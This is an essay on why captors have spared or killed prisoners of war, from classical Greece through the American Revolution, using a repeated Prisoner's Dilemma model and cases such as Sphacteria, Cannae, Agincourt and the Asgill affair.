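# Reciprocity and deterrence behind restraint toward captives and prisoners of war

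## Why a captor might spare a prisoner

A prisoner of war is a captured combatant whom law or custom entitles to protection. For most of history, an army could kill the people it captured, enslave them or sell them back to their families, and a captive (anyone whom an enemy holds in war) depended on the captor's interests and temper. The Geneva Conventions, the treaties that now govern the treatment of people in enemy hands, require captors to move prisoners away from the fighting, give them adequate shelter, food and medical care, and return them home when hostilities end (The National, 2023). Since 1949 these duties have not depended on how the enemy behaves. Students of war have long disagreed about whether captors keep such rules because they think them right or because the enemy holds prisoners too.

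A soldier who has just disarmed an enemy can kill him, release him or keep him. *What Is a Prisoner of War For?* (Hickman, 2008) describes captors as facing this choice throughout history. Release is risky because the man may rejoin his unit and fight again. Custody is expensive because prisoners need food, doctors, buildings and guards, and the guards are soldiers who could be at the front. During parts of the First World War, Austria-Hungary spent more on its 1.8 million prisoners than on explosives, according to *Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?* (Wallace, 2012). Killing the man takes few resources and rules out his return, so a cold-blooded captor would usually kill him if nothing else mattered.

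### Reasons to keep him alive

A captor who can sell his prisoner has a reason to keep him in good condition. *Efficient Plunder*, a later economics paper, summarises the argument of Frey and Buhofer's *Prisoners and Property Rights* (1988) as being that captors with property rights in their victims have strong incentives to treat them well. Ransom protects only captives with something to pay. In ancient times captors usually enslaved the rest, according to the encyclopedia entry *Prisoners of War*. A captor who wants labour also needs his captives alive, though only fit enough to work, and some captors have misjudged even that. In the Second World War, Germany treated Soviet prisoners in its mines so badly that it had to feed and house them better and shorten their hours before it got useful work out of them (Morrow 2001, *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties*).

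A captor can also exchange a live prisoner for one of his own men. This gives even a penniless private some value, provided the enemy holds someone the captor wants back and is willing to bargain. Modern treaties allow wartime exchanges but do not require them.

Deterrence here means restraint out of fear of retaliation, which also depends on each side holding some of the other's people. Morrow describes a case close to a controlled comparison. Nazi Germany treated the Polish soldiers it captured in 1939 badly. Other Poles escaped to the West, fought in Polish units alongside the British and French, and were captured by Germany later. Germany put these men in the same camps as British and French prisoners, let them have the same Red Cross parcels, and allowed them to hold elected posts among the prisoners. Britain had explicitly warned Germany to regard them as Commonwealth soldiers. Germany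 kept the two groups of Poles apart when the Red Cross pressed it to merge them. Other circumstances may have changed between 1939 and the later captures, but Nazi racial ideology had not, and Morrow concludes that the possibility of retaliation in kind overrode it.

Decent treatment can also shorten a war. Rumours about the fate of prisoners spread fast through an army, and soldiers who expect abuse tend to fight on in hopeless positions. Hickman notes that humane custody makes surrender more attractive. This can give a captor reason to treat prisoners well even when the enemy holds none of its men. But a government may also be tempted to abuse enemy prisoners, because its own troops will then expect the same in return and fight harder to avoid capture.

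A captor may also spare prisoners because others are watching, including allies, neutral governments, voters at home and perhaps a court after the war. Japan scrupulously met its treaty obligations to Russian prisoners in the war of 1904–05 and to German prisoners in the First World War. According to Morrow, it did so to gain sympathy among the Western powers. By the Second World War, its policy toward prisoners ranged from neglect to outright abuse. Law works partly through these observers, since a government that breaks a treaty it has ratified gives other states a reason to doubt its next promise.

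Finally, some captors spare prisoners because they believe that killing or abusing them is wrong. A rule that people follow for this reason, even when they would face no penalty for breaking it, is an internalized norm. Hickman doubts that this belief extends far to enemy prisoners, because neither leaders nor publics typically think they owe prisoners moral duties. Schumm, a former commander of US Army Reserve units for enemy prisoners, suggests in *Reflections from the Social Sciences* that a pragmatic view of humane treatment, as one half of an exchange, may itself be a cause of abuse. Guards who have learned to treat prisoners well only in exchange for something have no reason to do so when the other side has nothing to offer.

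### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

Reciprocity means treating the enemy's people as the enemy treats one's own. *Reciprocity in international relations* (Keohane 1986, International Organization) starts from the absence of any government above states, which means that whatever leads states to cooperate has to be consistent with sovereignty and self-help. Reciprocity is an obvious candidate, and the paper's abstract separates two kinds. Specific reciprocity is an exchange of things of equivalent value between particular partners, as when two enemies each feed the other's captured soldiers. In diffuse reciprocity, the values need not match closely, the partner may be a group rather than one state, and norms of obligation matter more. A government that treats prisoners well in the hope that neutrals will think better of it, or that some future enemy will remember, is relying on the diffuse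 kind.

In the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025), political scientist Bryan Peeler argues that the reformers who wrote the modern law rejected specific reciprocity but could not escape diffuse reciprocity. He thinks states that keep the rules without a matching return often still expect respect, legitimacy or restraint from somebody else. He even includes the soldier who treats prisoners humanely "because that's what makes us different", reasoning that the soldier wants the world to see his army as lawful and civilized. This stretches the term too far, because if wanting to be decent counts as a return, no act of mercy could show that reciprocity was absent. The term is more useful for cases where the captor expects other people to repay good conduct, while a captor who would behave the same way unobserved is acting from conviction.

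### Restraint as a repeated game

Game theorists model specific reciprocity with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two states at war each hold some of the other's soldiers. In every period, say a month, each state either treats its prisoners decently or abuses them. Treating them decently leaves the captor worse off by *c*, and having its own captured men treated decently leaves it better off by *b*. Within a single month, a state always does better by abusing its prisoners, because it avoids losing *c* and cannot change how the enemy treats prisoners that month. If both states reason this way and *b* is larger than *c*, both end up worse off than if they had shown restraint.

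Repetition can change the result. Suppose each side treats its prisoners decently until the other commits an abuse, and never does so again afterwards. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government places on next month relative to this one. A government that sticks to restraint gains *b* − *c* every month, and the whole stream is worth

(*b* − *c*) + *d*(*b* − *c*) + *d*²(*b* − *c*) + … = (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

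A government that abuses its prisoners gains *b* this month, because the enemy has not yet reacted, and nothing in later months. Restraint is at least as good when (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ *c*/*b*.

If *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, restraint brings in 6 a month, while abuse brings in 10 once. Restraint is worth at least as much as abuse when *d* is 0.4 or higher. At *d* = 0.5, the monthly gains from restraint are worth 12 in total, more than the 10 from abuse, but at *d* = 0.3 they are worth only about 8.6.

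If the government cares less about its captured men, so that *b* = 3, the threshold rises to 4/3, which no value of *d* can reach. Restraint fails however patient the government is, because it loses 4 and gains only 3 in each month that both sides treat prisoners well.

If the enemy holds none of the captor's men, *b* is 0 and the captor loses 4 a month by giving prisoners decent care. Geneva was roughly in this position in 1602, after it repelled an assault by the Duke of Savoy's army. The Genevans tried and executed 13 captured attackers in a single day, arguing that the men were criminals because the Duke had not declared war. Morrow recounts this in draft chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, a seminar series at New York University, and remarks that the Genevans did not have to worry about retaliation.

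The inequality shows only when restraint is possible. Mutual abuse can also sustain itself at any value of *d*, because a side that expects abuse whatever it does has no reason to accept *c*. Which pattern two enemies settle into depends on what each expects of the other. In the IILJ chapters, Morrow argues that treaties matter largely because they fix those expectations before the fighting starts. Real governments also need a more forgiving rule than the one in the model. Even disciplined armies contain soldiers who kill prisoners against orders, so a policy of ending all restraint after one abuse would collapse within weeks. Morrow expects states to overlook small breaches and respond to large ones irregularly and sometimes disproportionately.

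Joanne Gowa raised a broader objection to this approach in the same 1986 issue of International Organization. Reviewing the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on the repeated game, she pointed out that international life is neither as lawless nor as selfish as the game assumes, and that the approach gives too little weight to what happens inside states. Both points apply to prisoners, because the value of *b* comes from domestic politics and the model leaves out the captor's convictions.

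### Four predictions

The first prediction, which follows from the case of *b* = 0, is that restraint should weaken when only one side holds prisoners, because that side has none of its own men in enemy hands to protect.

Restraint should also weaken as a war nears its end, because the weight *d* combines a government's patience with the chance that the war will last another month. A government with patience of 0.9, facing *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, needs that chance to be at least 44% for restraint to be worthwhile. The problem would be worse if both sides knew the final month in advance. Each captor would abuse its prisoners in that month, which would make the threat of punishment empty in the month before, and so on back to the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces this reasoning to David Hume's two farmers, whose corn ripens on successive days. The farmer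 who gets help today has no reason to give it tomorrow. His neighbour foresees this and does not help, so both lose their harvests. Few wars have a known end, so a gradual weakening is more plausible than a complete collapse. The IILJ chapters similarly find that an agreement is hardest to sustain when one side is on the verge of victory, since the winner need not fear retaliation.

The prediction that restraint weakens near the end of a war concerns captors who had behaved well until then. In his later book, *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow reports from a statistical study of the twentieth century that violations of the laws of war occur early in wars, which seems to contradict the prediction. But a state that gains from abuse on the first day has no reason to wait, so many early offenders may be states that never meant to comply. A count of first violations is therefore little evidence of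 how captors who complied at first behave as a war ends.

A third prediction is that leaders who do not value their own captured men have little to lose by abusing the enemy's. This depends on how much policymakers value those men, not on how much their families do. In August 1941 Stalin issued an order declaring Soviet soldiers who surrendered to be traitors. Japanese military training taught that a soldier who surrendered would cease to exist in the eyes of his family and nation. Governments that depend on willing conscripts have more reason to care about their captured soldiers because, as Morrow argues, citizens serve more readily when they trust the state to protect them as far as it can.

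Last, restraint should weaken when a captor can hide abuse. If an abuse comes to light only with probability *q*, the threshold for *d* becomes *c*/(*c* + *q*(*b* − *c*)). With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, it rises from 0.4 to 0.57 if half of abuses come to light, and to 0.87 if one in ten does. Concealment on that scale is realistic. Japan denied the Red Cross access to the American and Commonwealth soldiers it captured in the first months of the Pacific war, and their governments took months, in some cases years, to learn how Japan was treating them.

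### When the enemy can offer nothing in return

While both sides hold prisoners, a fearful captor and a principled one behave alike, so most decent treatment is little evidence of motive. If *b* falls to zero, a captor who acted only from fear of the enemy should stop bearing *c*, while one who acted from conviction should continue. The best test of motive is therefore unilateral restraint, meaning decent treatment by a side that can expect nothing in return from the enemy. People would depend on the same kind of restraint if they faced an artificial intelligence far more capable than themselves, which they could neither threaten nor reward.

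Passing the test does not prove conviction, however, because setting *b* to zero removes only the enemy government from the calculation. The captor may still want labour, more surrenders, or the good opinion of neutrals. American treatment of Japanese prisoners in the Second World War shows how hard it is to separate conviction from other motives. Morrow calls it a notable exception to the usual pattern, in which both sides mistreat prisoners once major violations become state policy. Japan had not ratified the 1929 Geneva Convention and did not abide by it, while the United States broadly kept to its obligations toward the Japanese in its custody. Yet these prisoners were few and therefore took few resources to hold. Japan also held many Americans, whom the United States could still hope to help, and Wallace's article describes a concerted American effort, later in the war, to use good treatment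 to induce surrenders. Conviction may also have played a part.

If a captor turns cruel once the enemy can no longer retaliate, that seems to be clearer evidence that fear had restrained him. But a victorious army may take more prisoners in a few weeks than it can feed, so the burden of keeping them (*c*) rises just as the benefit of sparing them (*b*) falls, and either change could explain the deaths. The most informative cases are those in which the captor has ample food, the enemy is already beaten, no outsider is watching and nobody needs the prisoners' work.

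## Slaughter, slavery and ransom before 1600

A Greek soldier who surrendered on the battlefield dropped his shield, held out his empty hands and asked for his life. The victor could still kill him. Crowley (2020), in *Surviving Defeat*, describes surrender in classical Greece as an offer that neither religion nor the customs of war obliged the victor to accept. Mistreating a man after accepting his surrender was generally considered wrong, but victors sometimes did it anyway.

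Pritchett's *The Greek State at War* (1991) documents four outcomes for the defeated: death, enslavement, ransom and release. A survey on the history website Brewminate adds forced service in the captor's army. It also describes an early Greek custom that required victors to offer their prisoners for ransom after a battle, though it is hard to say how many victors complied. Athens ransomed 700 Boeotians in 506 BC and hung their chains on the Acropolis. About twelve years later, the Spartans trapped a defeated Argive force in a sacred grove. They called men out by telling them their ransom had arrived, killed those who came, and burned the grove with the rest inside.

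Any tally of these outcomes would understate how often men were killed after trying to surrender. Greek historians usually divided an army after a battle only into the living and the dead, so they counted these men together with those who died fighting.

Most of the killing happened while the beaten army was running away. Crowley argues that pursuers killed mainly for their own safety, though revenge and the prestige of a kill also played a part. A broken army had usually lost few men and could regroup. At Solygeia in 425 BC, a beaten Corinthian wing re-formed on high ground and chased the Athenians back to their ships. Every pursuer who stopped to escort a prisoner to the rear made such a rally more likely. Greeks took prisoners more readily in sieges, aboard captured ships, or when they had an enemy surrounded, because accepting a surrender then carried little risk.

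Prisoners remained dangerous after capture. In 377 BC, the Spartans locked up about 300 captured Theban sailors on the acropolis of Oreus and guarded them badly. The prisoners broke out and seized the acropolis, and the whole city revolted.

### When a slave market made sparing pay

A buyer could change this calculation. Sparing a captive is profitable when the price he will fetch exceeds what the captor spends on guarding and feeding him until the sale, plus the expected loss from an escape or counterattack in the meantime. Unlike a state in the repeated game, a captor with a buyer recovers what he spends on prisoners whatever the enemy does.

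Grown men did badly by this test. Greek men made troublesome slaves, which lowered their price, and they knew how to fight. Gaca (2010), in *The Andrapodizing of War Captives in Greek Historical Memory*, reconstructs what Greek authors meant by "andrapodizing" a city, which translators often render as selling its people into slavery. The attackers first killed enough of the fighting men to win. They then carried off mainly young women and children old enough to walk, and left old people and infants behind. Athens did this at Melos in 416 BC, killing the men and enslaving the women and children.

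The market that kept these captives alive also led some armies to go to war to acquire slaves. Soldiers raped many of the women they spared, so it would be a stretch to call this restraint mercy.

Roman armies could sell captives in bulk to dealers, who then had to guard them. Julius Caesar writes that in 57 BC he sold the people of a captured Belgic town in a single lot, and that the buyers counted 53,000. But Roman commanders did not always try to get the most money for their captives. When Scipio took New Carthage in Spain in 209 BC, he let his troops kill everyone they met until the citadel surrendered. The Greek historian Polybius thought the Romans did this to inspire terror. Scipio then sent the surviving citizens home. He kept about 2,000 craftsmen as public slaves, promising them freedom if they worked well, and sent the strongest of the other captives to row in his fleet.

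It also mattered who would receive the money. After an Athenian expedition to Sicily collapsed in 413 BC, the city of Syracuse held at least 7,000 prisoners, according to Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*. The city kept them in stone quarries, where many died of exposure, hunger and disease. After some seventy days it sold all of them except the Athenians and their Greek allies from Sicily and Italy. Individual soldiers had hidden more captives than the city held, intending to keep or sell them. These captives were probably treated better, as Frey and Buhofer would predict, because a captor lost money if his captive died.

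### Sphacteria

In 425 BC, twelve years before the disaster in Sicily, Athens captured soldiers who were worth far more as hostages than as slaves. The Athenians cut off a force from the Spartan side on Sphacteria, an island off south-western Greece. They overran most of the island, then paused before the final assault and invited the survivors to surrender. According to Thucydides, 420 hoplites (heavy infantry) had crossed to the island and 292 reached Athens alive, including 120 full Spartan citizens.

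Thucydides reports that the Athenians resolved to hold the prisoners until peace was made, but to kill them if the Peloponnesians invaded Attica, the countryside around Athens, before then. Sparta had reason to believe the threat, because in 430 BC the Athenians had executed a group of Peloponnesian envoys without trial. They had justified the executions by pointing to Sparta's killing of merchants caught at sea.

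Peloponnesian armies had invaded Attica in five of the war's first seven summers, but they did not return while Athens held the prisoners. Sparta repeatedly sent envoys to ask for the men. Thucydides says it was eager to recover them because the Spartans among them came from leading families and were related to the men who governed. The Athenians, emboldened by their success, refused any reasonable terms, and agreed to an armistice only after they lost the battle of Delium. Athens and Sparta made peace and then an alliance in 421 BC, and Thucydides records that Athens returned the prisoners soon afterwards.

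The threat did not stop Sparta from fighting elsewhere. In 424 BC it sent the commander Brasidas to northern Greece, where he took the valuable Athenian colony of Amphipolis. Athenian raids on Spartan territory also gave Sparta a reason to keep troops at home, so fear for the prisoners may not have been the only reason it gave up its main method of attacking Athens. But Sparta gave it up just when Athens threatened to kill the prisoners, so the threat probably made a difference.

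Athens could use the threat only as long as it kept the men alive. The city of Plataea had given up the same advantage in 431 BC. It captured 180 Thebans who had tried to seize the town by night, and threatened to kill them unless a Theban relief force withdrew. The force withdrew, and the Plataeans killed the prisoners anyway. When the town's starving garrison surrendered to Sparta four years later, the Plataeans had no hostages left to bargain with. The Thebans pressed for the garrison's execution, and Sparta killed more than 200 men.

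### Rome's refusal after Cannae

The Roman Senate valued its captured men much less. In 216 BC the Carthaginian general Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae, in southern Italy, and offered to sell back several thousand citizens. Livy, in book 22 of his history of Rome, puts the price of a foot soldier at 300 denarii (silver coins). Ten of the prisoners swore to return to Hannibal and went to Rome to plead for the rest.

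The Senate refused. In Livy's account, the senator Titus Manlius Torquatus argued that the men could have broken out of their camp at night, as others had done, but had chosen to stay and surrender. Livy adds that some senators did not want to drain the treasury or enrich Hannibal. Yet he remarks that the prisoners would have cost less than the 8,000 slaves Rome was buying at the time to serve as soldiers.

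Only a year earlier, Rome and Hannibal had exchanged prisoners man for man, with a payment in silver for each extra man. Polybius thought that Hannibal wanted the ransom money and also hoped to make Roman troops fight less stubbornly by showing them that they could lose and still be safe. By refusing to pay, the Senate showed its remaining soldiers that they had to win or die.

A government that treats its captured men as lost gives the enemy no reason to keep them alive for bargaining. Hannibal could still sell the Romans whose government had declined to ransom them to slave dealers, and many ended up in Greece. About two decades later, in 194 BC, the Roman commander Flamininus asked the Greeks to free these slaves. The Achaeans, a league of Greek cities, paid the owners 500 denarii a head, more than the ransom Rome had declined to pay. Livy calculated from the total cost that there were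 1,200 such slaves in Achaea alone.

### Exchanges between Byzantium and the caliphate

The Byzantine Empire, Rome's successor in the east, made great efforts to recover its captured people. In the ninth and tenth centuries it regularly exchanged prisoners with the Abbasid caliphate, the Muslim empire ruled from Iraq. The tenth-century historian al-Mas'udi lists about a dozen exchanges between 805 and 946, most of them at the Lamos River, near the frontier in southern Anatolia.

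Al-Tabari, another Muslim historian, describes the exchange of 845. The two sides built a pair of bridges, and a Muslim crossed one while a Byzantine crossed the other, so neither government had to trust the other with more than one person at a time. This was specific reciprocity between states, some nine centuries before European governments made such exchanges routine. The caliph al-Wathiq had too few Byzantines to match the Muslims on offer, so he bought more from slave owners in his own cities and released women from his palace. The exchange gave the state a reason to free people whom their owners would have kept.

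The caliph's officials asked the Muslim prisoners whether God had created the Qur'an, a disputed point of theology, and left those whose answers they rejected in Byzantine captivity. Earlier the same year, his government had executed 42 prominent Byzantine captives who, according to Byzantine tradition, had refused to convert to Islam. Both governments could negotiate over most prisoners and still punish a few as a warning to others.

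Threats could also improve prisoners' conditions between exchanges. Al-Tanukhi, a tenth-century judge, tells of a vizier who heard that the Byzantines were mistreating Muslim prisoners. The vizier had senior Christian clergy in the caliphate write to Constantinople, warning that Christians under Muslim rule would suffer for it. An envoy then visited the prisoners and found their treatment improved. The story makes the vizier look good and may be embellished. If it is broadly true, the caliphate ruled so many Christians that it could deter abuse without holding any Byzantine soldiers.

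### Ransom as private property

Christian armies in north-western Europe gradually stopped enslaving other Christians between about 1000 and 1200. An English church council condemned selling people in 1102. Scottish armies were still carrying off women from northern England in 1138, when a papal legate persuaded them to promise to free their captives. Churchmen had objected to the sale of Christians for centuries, so their disapproval alone cannot explain the timing. Demand for slaves also fell because lords could increasingly get labour from serfs, peasants who owed them work and could not leave.

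The historian John Gillingham regards the end of slave-taking as a major change in how armies treated non-combatants, because soldiers no longer had a commercial reason to hunt women and children. In the Mediterranean, Christians and Muslims continued to enslave each other.

Without a slave market, a captive's price depended on what he or his friends could pay. By the fourteenth century, soldiers and courts treated him as the property of the man who had accepted his surrender. The captive promised to be a loyal prisoner, often handing over a glove or helmet as a token, and the captor promised to spare his life. The captor could sell his claim to the ransom or leave it to his heirs. He could also let the prisoner go home on parole, a promise to pay or return.

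During the Hundred Years War, English armies came to divide ransoms by thirds. A soldier gave a third to his captain, and the captain gave a third of that share to the king. From a ransom of £900, the soldier would keep £600, the captain £200 and the king £100. The king could also claim prisoners of the highest rank, in return for compensation.

Men took great risks to defend these rights. Two English squires, Robert Hawley and John Shakell, held the Count of Denia prisoner after the battle of Nájera in 1367 and released him in exchange for his son, who became their hostage. When the Crown demanded the hostage, they refused and were imprisoned in the Tower of London. They escaped to Westminster Abbey, where royal officers killed Hawley in 1378. Lawsuits over the ransom continued into the next century.

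A captor with a secure claim to a ransom had strong reason to protect his prisoner, even from other men on his own side. He also had a reason to make captivity unpleasant, since a miserable prisoner's family might pay sooner.

Poor soldiers were much less safe, because they could pay little ransom and were as much trouble to guard as knights. Partly out of contempt for commoners, knights often killed beaten infantry whom they could have captured. But Rémy Ambühl's study of prisoners in the Hundred Years War shows that men of modest rank also bought their freedom.

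Ransom could save a rich man only if his enemy was willing to accept it. At Courtrai in 1302, the leaders of an army of Flemish townsmen forbade their men to take prisoners or plunder during the battle. The Flemings killed hundreds of French nobles, including the commander, Robert of Artois, who is said to have offered to surrender. Matthew Strickland, a historian of Anglo-Norman warfare, explains knightly restraint partly by the expectation of similar treatment in return. Townsmen who expected knights to kill them even if they surrendered had little reason to spare knights.

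### Danger at Agincourt and revenge at Nicopolis

Henry V of England gave the best-known order to kill captives who were worth a ransom. On 25 October 1415, his outnumbered army defeated the French at Agincourt and took many prisoners. Then French raiders attacked the English baggage, and a fresh French force seemed about to charge. The prisoners stood behind the English line, on a field littered with weapons, and Henry ordered his men to kill them.

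Chroniclers who were at the battle say many captors refused to kill their prisoners because they did not want to lose the ransoms, so Henry had to assign an esquire and 200 archers to do it. The *Gesta Henrici Quinti*, by a chaplain in his army, reports that the English spared the dukes of Orléans and Bourbon and a few other prominent men. Crowley attributes the massacre to the threat prisoners pose to their captors. The killing stopped once the French attack failed to come, which supports his explanation.

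Henry's soldiers had more reason than he did to spare their prisoners. A captor who killed his prisoner would lose a ransom that might make him rich, and one prisoner added little to the danger. Henry would receive about a ninth of most ransoms, but he could lose his army and his life in a defeat. A captor's ownership of a prisoner protected that prisoner only as long as the commander did not overrule the captor.

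The English put Ghillebert de Lannoy, a wounded Flemish nobleman, in a house with ten or so other prisoners, and set fire to it when the alarm went up. He crawled out, but within hours English soldiers captured him again. They sold him to Sir John Cornwall, who eventually released him for 1,200 gold crowns and a horse. Antoine, Duke of Brabant, would have brought a far larger ransom, but he had hurried to the battle without his proper armour and colours. The Brabant chronicler Edmond de Dynter believed the English killed him as a prisoner because they did not know who he was.

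In September 1396, the Ottoman sultan Bayezid I defeated a crusading army made up largely of French, Burgundian and Hungarian troops at Nicopolis, on the Danube. The crusaders had massacred the prisoners they held shortly before the battle, and Bayezid also saw how many of his men had died. The next day he ordered a mass execution of captives, although the danger had already passed.

Johann Schiltberger, a Bavarian who was about sixteen, later described waiting to be executed. The sultan ordered each captor to kill his own prisoners and appointed others to do it if he refused. Schiltberger survived because the Ottomans spared captives under twenty, and he spent some thirty years in servitude in the East. The executions went on until late in the day, when the sultan's advisers begged him to stop. Schiltberger put the dead at 10,000, but modern estimates range from a few hundred to about 3,000.

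Bayezid kept some of the richest lords alive, largely for ransom, including John, Count of Nevers and heir to Burgundy, and the French marshal Boucicaut, whom the English would capture at Agincourt nineteen years later. Their ransom was 200,000 gold ducats. The massacre is a poor example of deterrence because a reprisal is meant to make an enemy stop its unlawful acts, and the crusading army that had killed the Ottoman prisoners no longer existed. Bayezid may have hoped to frighten future crusaders, though revenge seems the simpler explanation.

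### Mercy that price does not explain

Before 1600, a captive's survival depended a good deal on how much money the captor could get for them. Captors had reason to spare young people they could sell and wealthy men whose families could pay a ransom. They had less reason to spare the old, infants, the badly wounded and soldiers with no money. In civil wars, even rich captives might be killed. The diplomat Philippe de Commynes reports Edward IV of England as saying that, whenever he won a battle, he ordered his men to spare the commoners and kill the lords. In the Wars of the Roses, a captured lord was a rival, and the king could confiscate his estates without accepting a ransom.

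Some acts of mercy brought in no money. In 427 BC the Athenians voted to kill every adult man in Mytilene, a rebellious ally, and to enslave the women and children. The next day they reconsidered. Diodotus argued for sparing most of the men, telling the assembly to ignore pity and consider its interests, because rebels who expected death would never surrender. Athens spared most of the men but executed the ringleaders. Thucydides says, however, that the Athenians reopened the debate because they had begun to think the decree cruel. Laudator Temporis Acti's *Fate of Captives and Detainees* (2006) reproduces, from Pritchett's book, the historian W. W. Tarn's remark that no Greek public man was recorded as showing pity. That may be true of individual statesmen, but the Mytilene debate makes it harder to accept of the assembly.

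Knights in the twelfth century also had mixed motives. The monk Orderic Vitalis heard that only three of about 900 knights died at Brémule in 1119, when Henry I of England defeated Louis VI of France. He attributed this to their armour, their fear of God and their fellowship in arms, and said the victors were keener to capture the fugitives than to kill them. The prospect of ransom could explain that preference, so the low death toll does not show how much the knights' beliefs mattered.

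Agesilaus, king of Sparta, provides a clearer case. After he won the battle of Coronea in 394 BC, about eighty enemy soldiers took refuge in a temple of Athena. He had them surrounded and could have killed or sold them, but he gave them safe conduct, apparently out of respect for the goddess. Such piety protected people only in sacred places, and not always there, as the case of the Argives shows. In 458 BC, the Athenians trapped a group of fleeing Corinthians in an ordinary field and stoned them all to death.

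## Parole and prisoner exchange, 1700 to 1865

Medieval soldiers owned the men they captured, but by 1700 European governments had largely taken control of prisoners. According to Oxford University Press's OUPblog, these governments began to free all prisoners by peace treaty during the seventeenth century, without compensating the captors. France and the Dutch Republic did this at Nijmegen in 1678.

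Governments mainly wanted to weaken the enemy's army and get their own men back, so even poor prisoners had some value to them, as they had not to a soldier who wanted his prisoner's money. Enemies set the terms for releasing prisoners in written agreements called cartels. A cartel that France and the Dutch signed in 1675 provided for exchanging prisoners of equal worth, or for ransom at a fixed price for each rank.

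### How parole worked

An officer waiting for exchange could usually avoid prison by giving his parole. He promised either to stay in a particular town or, if his captors let him go home, not to fight until his own side had released an enemy officer in return. Parole saved the captor the expense of guarding him and reduced the risk of letting him go.

According to Brown's *Register of British Officer Prisoners Held at Verdun 1804-1813*, British officers held by France at Verdun during the Napoleonic Wars signed a promise not to escape. They lodged with townspeople and reported to the police twice a day. French officers held in Britain could walk up to a mile from their assigned town, and at Whitchurch an oak tree marked the limit.

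The publisher's description of Heinzen's *Prisoners of War and Military Honour, 1789-1918* likens parole to pawning one's honour. An officer who ran away could lose his good name among fellow officers, be sent back by his own government, or be locked up if his captors caught him. Captors also had a reason to keep offering parole. Napoleon revived the practice partly to secure the same treatment for French officers abroad, as Elodie Duché explains in her chapter *Prisoners of War* (2022).

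In June 1793 France's revolutionary government rejected parole and encouraged its officers to break their word and return to the fighting. Scheipers's *Prisoners and Detainees in War* (2011) reports that most officers still felt bound by their promise. This is fairly good evidence that they had internalized the norm, since their own government had told them to ignore it. But enough broke their word to convince Britain that France was undermining the system.

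### The cartel of 1759

On 6 February 1759, during the Seven Years' War, Britain and France signed a *Treaty and convention, for the sick, wounded, and prisoners of war* at Sluys, in Flanders. They agreed to exchange soldiers man for man and officers rank for rank. A side that ran out of prisoners could pay for the rest of its men. A Franco-British cartel of 1780 set modest prices, from one pound for a common sailor or soldier to sixty for an admiral or field marshal.

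These payments allowed exchange to continue when one side had captured more men. Prisoners also cost their captors less than they would today, because a prisoner's own government was supposed to pay for his food and clothing. The *Treaty of Paris, 10 February 1763*, which ended the war, freed all prisoners without ransom but required each crown to repay what the other had advanced for the prisoners' upkeep. In the repeated game, this arrangement lowers *c*, the captor's cost of decent treatment.

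*„Ihr traget die Ketten der gesittetsten Völker Europas!“*, a Katholische Akademie in Bayern essay on the war, describes how officials from the prisoners' own side entered enemy territory to buy them supplies. Captors treated these officials as neutral. The officials could see how the prisoners lived, which made abuse harder to hide.

Good treatment did not guarantee exchange. Suppose a government gains *v* when it recovers a soldier and loses *w* when the enemy recovers one. A one-for-one exchange is worthwhile for that government only if *v* is greater than *w*, and both governments must judge the exchange worthwhile. Britain regularly exchanged French soldiers but often kept French sailors until the war ended, because France had few trained seamen to replace them. The Sluys cartel covered only land forces.

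Austria likewise saw that Prussia would struggle to replace its captured men, and their exchanges worked badly. Frederick II of Prussia used his prisoners as leverage, and each side accused the other of barbarity and carried out reprisals. In western Germany, France exchanged prisoners with Britain's allies until the end of the war. Some men returned to combat ten days after their capture, so exchange also helped the armies keep fighting.

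Renaud Morieux's *The Society of Prisoners* (2019) studies captivity in the Anglo-French wars of the eighteenth century. Hunt's review of the book, *Prisoner Regimes and a Transnational History from Below* (2021), notes that fear of reprisals always partly drove policy toward prisoners. Reciprocity even affected whether captors treated Black soldiers and sailors as prisoners of war or sold them. Captors in the Caribbean commonly sold them. When French forces on Martinique negotiated their surrender, they asked for prisoner-of-war status for the free Black men they had armed, but the British preferred to enslave them.

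### Threats and prison ships in the American Revolution

When Britain's American colonies rebelled in 1775, George III declared the rebels traitors, and treason carried the death penalty. That August George Washington warned the British general Thomas Gage that he would treat British prisoners exactly as Gage treated Americans. Gage replied that under the law the rebels were destined to hang, but that he had treated them kindly. Washington ordered some captured officers to jail, then cancelled the order while they were on their way there.

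Britain did not try captured American soldiers for treason, at first because it hoped for a negotiated settlement and did not want to lose public sympathy. After nearly 6,000 British and German troops surrendered at Saratoga in October 1777, it also had to fear retaliation against its own captured troops, and exchanges became much more frequent.

Washington knew that threats could backfire on the side with more men in enemy hands. In early 1777 Congress ordered harsh confinement for a British lieutenant colonel and five German officers, in retaliation for Britain's treatment of the captured general Charles Lee. Washington objected that the British held far more captured officers than the Americans did and could treat them just as harshly.

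The Americans had less success in preventing deaths from neglect. The British kept thousands of prisoners in New York, many on old ships moored off Brooklyn. The historian Edwin Burrows estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 of the men captured around the city in 1776 died within two months. Estimates of deaths on the prison ships over the whole war exceed 10,000, mostly from disease, though the records are poor.

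Washington could answer a hanging, which was a public act, with another hanging, but blame for a death from typhus was harder to assign. By custom Congress was responsible for feeding its captured soldiers, but it could barely feed Washington's army. This let the British blame the Americans for conditions that Britain itself had the power to improve.

### The Asgill affair

In April 1782, six months after the British surrender at Yorktown, American Loyalists took Captain Joshua Huddy, a New Jersey militia officer, from British custody and hanged him. They pinned a note to his body saying that they had killed him in retaliation for the death of Philip White, a Loyalist whom the rebels had killed. Washington demanded that the British hand over Richard Lippincott, the officer who had led the hanging. The British court-martialled Lippincott instead, and acquitted him because he had believed he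 was following orders.

Washington had meanwhile ordered his officers to choose a British captain by lot and prepare to execute him. They drew Charles Asgill, aged 20, who had surrendered at Yorktown. The surrender terms expressly ruled out reprisals, so hanging him would have broken Washington's own agreement.

Asgill's mother appealed to the French foreign minister, the Comte de Vergennes, who forwarded her letter to Washington and asked him to spare her son. France had helped win at Yorktown, so Congress could hardly ignore the request. In November it voted to free Asgill.

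The threat may have had some effect, because the British command condemned Huddy's killing and took away the Loyalists' authority over prisoners. But the war was almost over, and Britain wanted peace anyway. Washington had also put himself in a difficult position, because hanging Asgill would kill an innocent man and offend an ally, but sparing him would look weak. The French appeal gave him an acceptable reason to spare Asgill.

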